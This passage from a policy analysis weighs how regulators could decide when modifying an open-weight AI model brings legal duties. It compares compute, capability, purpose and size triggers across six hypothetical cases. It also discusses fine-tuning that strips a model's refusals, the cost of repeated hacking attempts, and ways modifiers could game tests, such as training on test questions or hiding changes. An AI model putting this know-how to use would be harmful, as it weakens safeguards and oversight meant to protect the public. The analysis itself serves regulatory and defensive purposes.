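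Linking a modified model to actual harm is harder still. Williams and colleagues point out that press coverage usually focuses on the misuse rather than on which model someone used or whether it had been modified. Modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have made more realistic deepfakes possible, and reporters have documented sexual deepfakes of celebrities, but nobody has established which of them came from modified models. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that modifications are harmless.

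In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest that developers could do this indirectly by studying abuse of similar hosted models, monitoring modified versions on public sites and sharing reports of incidents. These methods could reveal new kinds of misuse, but they wouldn't show how common it is.

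### Small additions and easier access

The main objection to using the best available model as the baseline is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one available. Starting from 55, eight releases could take the score to 79, and each would have passed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own method, a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level, so they say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

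The same could happen with modifications if each modifier compared its model only with the previous version. One remedy is to fix the baseline at what was available on a set date. Another is to limit total risk as well as each increase. Koessler and colleagues, who usually prefer limits on the increase, concede that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for any risk limit alone to decide cases. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers periodically check whether cumulative capability gains should change their release threshold.

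A modified model can also add risk without being more capable than the best available model, because it may be easier to use. A ready-made copy with its refusals removed adds little for an expert who could have removed them, but it gives an ordinary user all the help that the released model would refuse to give. A second such copy therefore adds almost nothing only if it is no easier to get and run than the first.

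The cost of running a model also affects how much risk it adds. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the four, but someone could run it about 71 times for the price of one run with either closed model. Repetition helps with some kinds of attack more than others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this number of attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

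Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that the largest open-weight models are so expensive to run and fine-tune that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Shrinking a model whose safeguards have been removed, for example by quantisation, can therefore add risk because more people can afford to run it, even if the smaller version scores a few points lower.

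## Six modifications put through each trigger

Each trigger looks sensible on the examples its supporters choose, so this section compares them more fairly by applying all of them to the same six cases. The cases are imaginary, but most resemble real experiments or products.

| Case | What the modifier does | Base model's training | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal run | An individual trains a very capable open-weight model on 100 examples that weaken its refusals, then uploads it | 5×10²⁵ FLOP, 15 trillion tokens | one 60-millionth |
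| Merge | A hobbyist averages two fine-tuned versions of the same model and uploads the result | 5×10²⁵ FLOP, 15 trillion tokens | almost none |
| Reasoning run | A 20-person start-up trains a model on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger one and publishes it | 5×10²⁴ FLOP, 10 trillion tokens | one 400,000th |
| Language run | A telecoms company with revenue of $3 billion trains a model on 800 billion tokens of Indonesian and sells it | 8.4×10²³ FLOP, 2 trillion tokens | 40% |
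| Biology run | A 30-person biotech firm trains a model on 50 million tokens of specialist papers and shares it with other laboratories | 5×10²⁵ FLOP, 15 trillion tokens | one 300,000th |
| Hiring tool | A 40-person software firm fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 old job applications so that it ranks new ones | 5×10²⁵ FLOP, 15 trillion tokens | about one-millionth |

The triggers need assumptions too. The capability-profile trigger has a limit of 1.0, slightly less than the distance between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2. The GovAI sequence is the three-question procedure by Williams and colleagues of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and here its rules cover only base models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The intended-purpose trigger uses the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The developer-size trigger uses annual revenue above $500 million, California's figure without its further condition that the firm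 trains frontier models.

Here, a modification ought to bring duties if a careful regulator would want somebody to assess the model before other people rely on it or get hold of it. The refusal run meets this standard, assuming nobody has published an equally capable model without refusals. So does the hiring tool, because a biased ranking could deny people jobs. The biology run meets it if the papers make the model more useful for dangerous laboratory work than anything already available. The reasoning run is the most doubtful of the four, and it qualifies only because nobody seems to have measured dangerous skills after such training. The merge and the language run don't qualify, assuming both models still refuse as they did before.

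In the next table, a hit means the trigger imposes duties on a modifier who ought to have them, whether or not the modifier complies. A pass means the trigger correctly imposes no duties. A question mark means the result depends on judgement.

| Case | Duties warranted? | One-third test | Capability profile | GovAI sequence | Intended purpose | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal run | Yes | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss | Miss |
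| Merge | No | Pass? | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reasoning run | Yes? | Miss | Miss? | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Language run | No | False alarm | Pass? | Pass | Pass | False alarm |
| Biology run | Yes? | Miss | Miss | Hit? | Miss | Miss |
| Hiring tool | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss? | Hit | Miss |

These six cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Most real modifications are small and harmless, so in a table of a hundred typical ones nearly every cell would be a pass. The one-third test's misses are also partly due to scope, because the AI Act covers hiring tools under its separate rules on high-risk systems.

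### The cells that could change

Whether the refusal run adds risk depends on the baseline. Someone who thinks the original developer should have expected the change would say the run adds no risk. The four misses in that row would then become passes, and the GovAI sequence's hit would become a false alarm.

The merge does not trigger the one-third test unless the hobbyist has to count all the compute used to produce the second version. In that case, the hobbyist would be the provider of a model with systemic risk.

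The GovAI sequence excludes the reasoning run at the first question because the base model is below 10²⁵ FLOP. If the base model were above that threshold, a marked gain on hacking tests could create duties under the third question, but only if someone ran those tests. The capability profile might flag the run with a limit of 0.6 if the change were as large as in the earlier mathematics example, but that limit would leave little room for random variation in the scores.

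The language run is a false alarm only in terms of danger. The company has trained on 800 billion tokens, so it is reasonable to require a copyright policy and a published summary of the data. The result is also uncertain, because the European Commission allows a 30% error in each estimate. A true share of 40% could appear as anything from about 22% to 74%, so an honest company could conclude that it has no duties. The company might also avoid the duties by having the original developer do the training, since, as Orrick notes, the test covers only outsiders.

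The language run passes the profile, assuming the test questions are in English. If they were in Indonesian, the comprehension score could jump and cause a false alarm.

The biology firm hasn't changed the model's refusals, so the GovAI sequence catches the modification only if the firm has reason to suspect a problem, such as a warning from the original developer or a test result. A rule based on the type of data would be more direct, but a strict one would also catch many harmless medical projects.

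The intended-purpose trigger applies to the hiring tool however the firm builds it. CERRE describes a version that sends CVs to a general chatbot with fixed instructions and gets back a ranked list. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though no weights change. Splitting the work between two models wouldn't avoid this, because under the draft guidelines that Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, the Commission would assess them together.

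The same trigger can produce false alarms that the table doesn't include. In another of CERRE's examples, university teachers use a general chatbot to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand. Education is on the high-risk list, but it isn't clear whether this use falls under it. If it does, many universities would be providers of high-risk systems.

### What each trigger takes to administer

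| Trigger | Who measures | When the answer is known | What a regulator can check | Cost to a small firm | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third test | Modifier | Usually before training | Invoices, logs, size of the dataset | Close to nothing if the original compute is public | Stop just below a third, or learn from a stronger model |
| Capability profile | Modifier or a testing body | After training | The scores, by retesting both models | Little computing, several days of skilled work | Train on the test questions |
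| GovAI sequence | Modifier, with help from the original developer | Partly before training, partly after | Refusals before and after, and the safety argument | Low for a refusal test, high for a full safety case | Choose an unregulated base model, or avoid finding out |
| Intended purpose | Modifier, often with a lawyer | Before training | Manuals, advertising, customers | Low to classify the product, high to comply | Write a vague description or a disclaimer |
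| Developer size | Accountant | Before training | Accounts and payroll | Close to nothing | Buy the model from a small contractor |

The triggers that a modifier can apply before training are mostly the least useful to a regulator for judging danger. The partial exception is intended purpose, which works well for products with a stated use. Williams and colleagues also note that some modifiers can't accurately report how much compute they have used, and suggest counting training data instead. For plain fine-tuning, counting data gives the same answer, and a small firm can get the number from its own files.

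The duties that follow a trigger can be a greater burden than the trigger itself. The telecoms company would need documentation as well as its copyright policy and data summary. If it doesn't sign the EU's code of practice, the European Commission expects it to explain how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The software firm with the hiring tool needs technical details that only the chatbot's developer has. The developer can avoid one duty to help by forbidding high-risk uses, but CERRE points out that a separate article requires component suppliers to agree in writing what help they will give, and it has no such exception.

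The EU's AI Office used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information to model providers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set concerned security, monitoring and independent evaluations of models. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks. The summary is among the cheapest duties in the Act to meet, so the AI Office evidently has to follow up even on easy rules.

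The requests are binding, and if the answers fall short the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. But Mondaq describes these as powers over providers. On a plain reading, a modifier below the one-third line isn't a provider, so the AI Office can't use them to find out how the modifier changed the model. It would have to rely on public information or on complaints, which the Act allows firms that build on a model to make against its provider. National authorities, which have their own powers, would normally deal with the hiring tool.

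### The price and noise of a test

Testing is the main expense for any trigger based on results. Nobody seems to publish standard prices for it, but the computing cost is easy to estimate.

The 2023 study of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tested refusals with 330 requests. Putting them to a model before and after modification would cost a few dollars in chip time, even for the largest base model among the six cases. Deliberate weakening of refusals would also be fairly easy to distinguish from chance variation. If an unchanged model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, two tests of 330 requests will usually differ by less than about 3.3 percentage points. The study's deliberate attempts to weaken refusals raised the rate by around 80 points or more once they used 50 examples.

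Dangerous skills are harder to measure. Suppose the original model completes a hacking task in 30% of attempts and the modified model in 50%. With ten attempts each, that would be three successes against five, which could easily be luck. A tester needs about 93 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI's long runs on a simulated network cost between $1.19 and $85 each, depending on the model, so 186 attempts at those prices would cost about $220 to $15,800. The refusal run would cost about $1 in chip time.

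Labour is a separate cost. A specialist has to set up the tests, look for mistakes and read the results, and a week of that at an assumed $100 an hour costs $4,000. Tests with people cost more. Paying the 153 novices in the 2025 laboratory trial $20 an hour, for only ten hours a week over eight weeks, would cost about $245,000 before any laboratory expenses. No small firm could run such a trial, and there are too many modified models for a government to run one for each.

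Two testers can also get different results from the same model, as with the ten-point gap between two groups' mathematics scores for the unmodified Qwen model. The European Commission wrote in its July 2025 guidelines that outside evaluators were "still developing" and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. It promised to take this into account in enforcement and, if necessary, to work out a common approach. The practical remedy for a trigger is to have the same tester put the same questions to the original and modified models on the same day, because most quirks of the procedure will then affect both scores.

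### Combining the triggers

No single trigger handles all six cases, so it's natural to combine them. The next table shows three combinations.

The first trigger keeps the one-third test but adds duties for anyone who publishes a modified version of a regulated model if the modification has reduced its refusals by more than a set amount. The second gives duties to everyone who modifies a regulated model and offers it to others, unless they stay within limits that the original developer has tested. The third requires everyone who modifies a regulated model and offers it to others to fill in a short form, which a regulator uses to choose which models to test.

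| Case | One-third test plus refusal test | Developer-tested limits | Registration and selected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal run | Hit | Hit | Hit? |
| Merge | Pass | False alarm? | Pass |
| Reasoning run | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Language run | False alarm | Pass | Pass |
| Biology run | Miss | Hit | Hit? |
| Hiring tool | Miss | Miss | Hit? |

### Compute with an exception for refusals

Adding a refusal test to the one-third test catches the most serious modification that the one-third test misses, but not the others. It also adds false alarms, because harmless training can weaken refusals too. How many depends on where the regulator sets the limit. In the 2023 study, training on harmless data raised the two models' rates of harmful answers by about 12 to 26 percentage points. A limit of 10 points would trigger duties for all of those runs. A limit of 40 would trigger duties for none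 of them, and deliberate removal of refusals would still far exceed it. But a 2026 experiment found rises of more than 50 points after training on 100 harmless examples, so even a limit of 40 would catch some people who meant no harm.

That may be acceptable, because a very capable model that has lost half its refusals is dangerous whatever its modifier intended. The modifier can often repair much of the damage by adding examples of proper refusals, so the duty could simply be to repair the model and test it again before publishing. The test would still miss a change the modifier had deliberately hidden.

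A simpler way to avoid the false alarm over the language run is to separate the duties. Using more than a third of the original compute would trigger the duties about data and documentation, which suit a run of that size, and only a test result would trigger the duties about dangerous capabilities. This matters more for large base models. If the telecoms company had started from a model with systemic risk, the present rule would give it the heaviest duties in the Act for teaching the model Indonesian. Separating the duties would allow a new kind of miss, because a very large run could add a dangerous skill that the chosen tests don't cover. A regulator could reduce that risk by treating heavy compute use as a reason for broader testing.

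### Limits that the original developer has tested

A safe harbour is a set of conditions that guarantee someone has no further duties. The AI Act already has one for high-risk systems, an exemption for changes the provider planned in its first assessment. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for models. They compare it with the United States' requirement that makers of food additives put directions on the label so that food companies stay within safe amounts.

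Suppose a developer publishes a limit of 100 million tokens. The refusal run uses 250,000 tokens and the biology run 50 million, so a limit on size alone would allow both. The conditions would also have to exclude listed subjects and require the modified model to pass a refusal test.

Even then the safe harbour would rest on a sample of fine-tuning runs, since Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no way to calculate the effects of fine-tuning in advance. If the developer tries 30 different runs and all the resulting models are safe, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten similar runs would produce an unsafe model. Getting below one in a hundred would take about 300 runs, all with safe results. At 100 million tokens each, 300 runs on the model that took 5×10²⁵ FLOP would cost some $112,000 in chip time at $2 an hour, compared with roughly $56 million for the original training.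 The developer could afford this, and it would spare thousands of modifiers from testing for themselves.

Safe harbours remove false alarms among routine projects and give well-meaning firms a clear answer before they start. They add misses wherever the developer's tests were poor or its sample left out some popular kind of modification. They can also add false alarms, because a developer worried about blame will set tight limits. The merge is one example, since few developers are likely to test what happens when a stranger averages two versions of their model. Williams and colleagues worry that such rules could push developers to forbid modifications altogether. They also foresee a developer setting up a subsidiary to do the training that the rules forbid, and suggest holding responsible whoever has economic control of the work.

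Hosted models are easier to control because the developer can refuse a fine-tuning job that exceeds the limits, or check the result before the customer can use it. Williams and colleagues give 10% of the original compute as an example limit, though that would be about six million times too high to catch the refusal run.

### Registration for many, tests for few

Under the European rules Williams and colleagues describe, a company can make minor changes to a licensed medicine by notifying the regulator, but needs approval before it makes a major one. A register of modified models could work similarly. Modifiers would fill in a form stating which model they started from, how they changed it, which subjects the training data covered, how often the model refused requests before and after the change, and what the modified model is for.

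The burden depends on how many modifications need a form. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for customising OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Only some of the models these organisations modified, and only some of the many modified models on Hugging Face, start from a model that the rules would cover. If 100,000 modifications a year each needed a form that took half an hour, the total would be 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 29 people, which is modest when spread over everyone involved.

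The regulator couldn't test all 100,000 models. If 50 were dangerous and it tested 1,000 a year at random, it would find about one every two years. If it used answers on the form to identify 2,000 suspicious models, including 40 of the dangerous ones, and tested 1,000 of those a year, it would find about 20 a year. The biology run would probably be among the suspicious models, because the firm has no reason to hide what it trained on. The regulator could identify the hiring tool from the answer about purpose and refer it to the national authority.

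Someone who deliberately strips a model's refusals may ignore the registration form or lie on it. Registration would still help a little, because an unregistered copy on a public site would itself be a breach, and nobody would have to prove what the uploader knew. Sites that host models could ask for a registration number before accepting a modified version of a regulated model. Williams and colleagues leave rules for such sites to later research. Registration would still miss copies that people share privately.

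Williams and colleagues take another use for a register from European food law, which requires food businesses to know who supplied each product and whom they supplied it to, so that a regulator can trace contamination in both directions. If every form named the parent model, a regulator could trace a series of modifications back to the last version with a valid safety case, and the developer of a base model could learn how people had changed it. But a hobbyist with a harmless merge would have to fill in one more form, and people might publish less, or under false names.

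All three combinations miss the reasoning run, because its base model falls outside the rules. Tracing parentage could be extended to catch it. The start-up trained on solutions from a stronger model, and if that teacher is regulated, the form could list it as a second parent. The regulator would need to know only which model the teacher was, not how much compute it used. The rule would have to be limited to deliberate training on a regulated model's answers, since chatbot text is now all over the web and almost every new model has been trained on some of it. It would also be hard to enforce against developers who didn't disclose the teacher, because a finished model has no record of which models' answers it was trained on.
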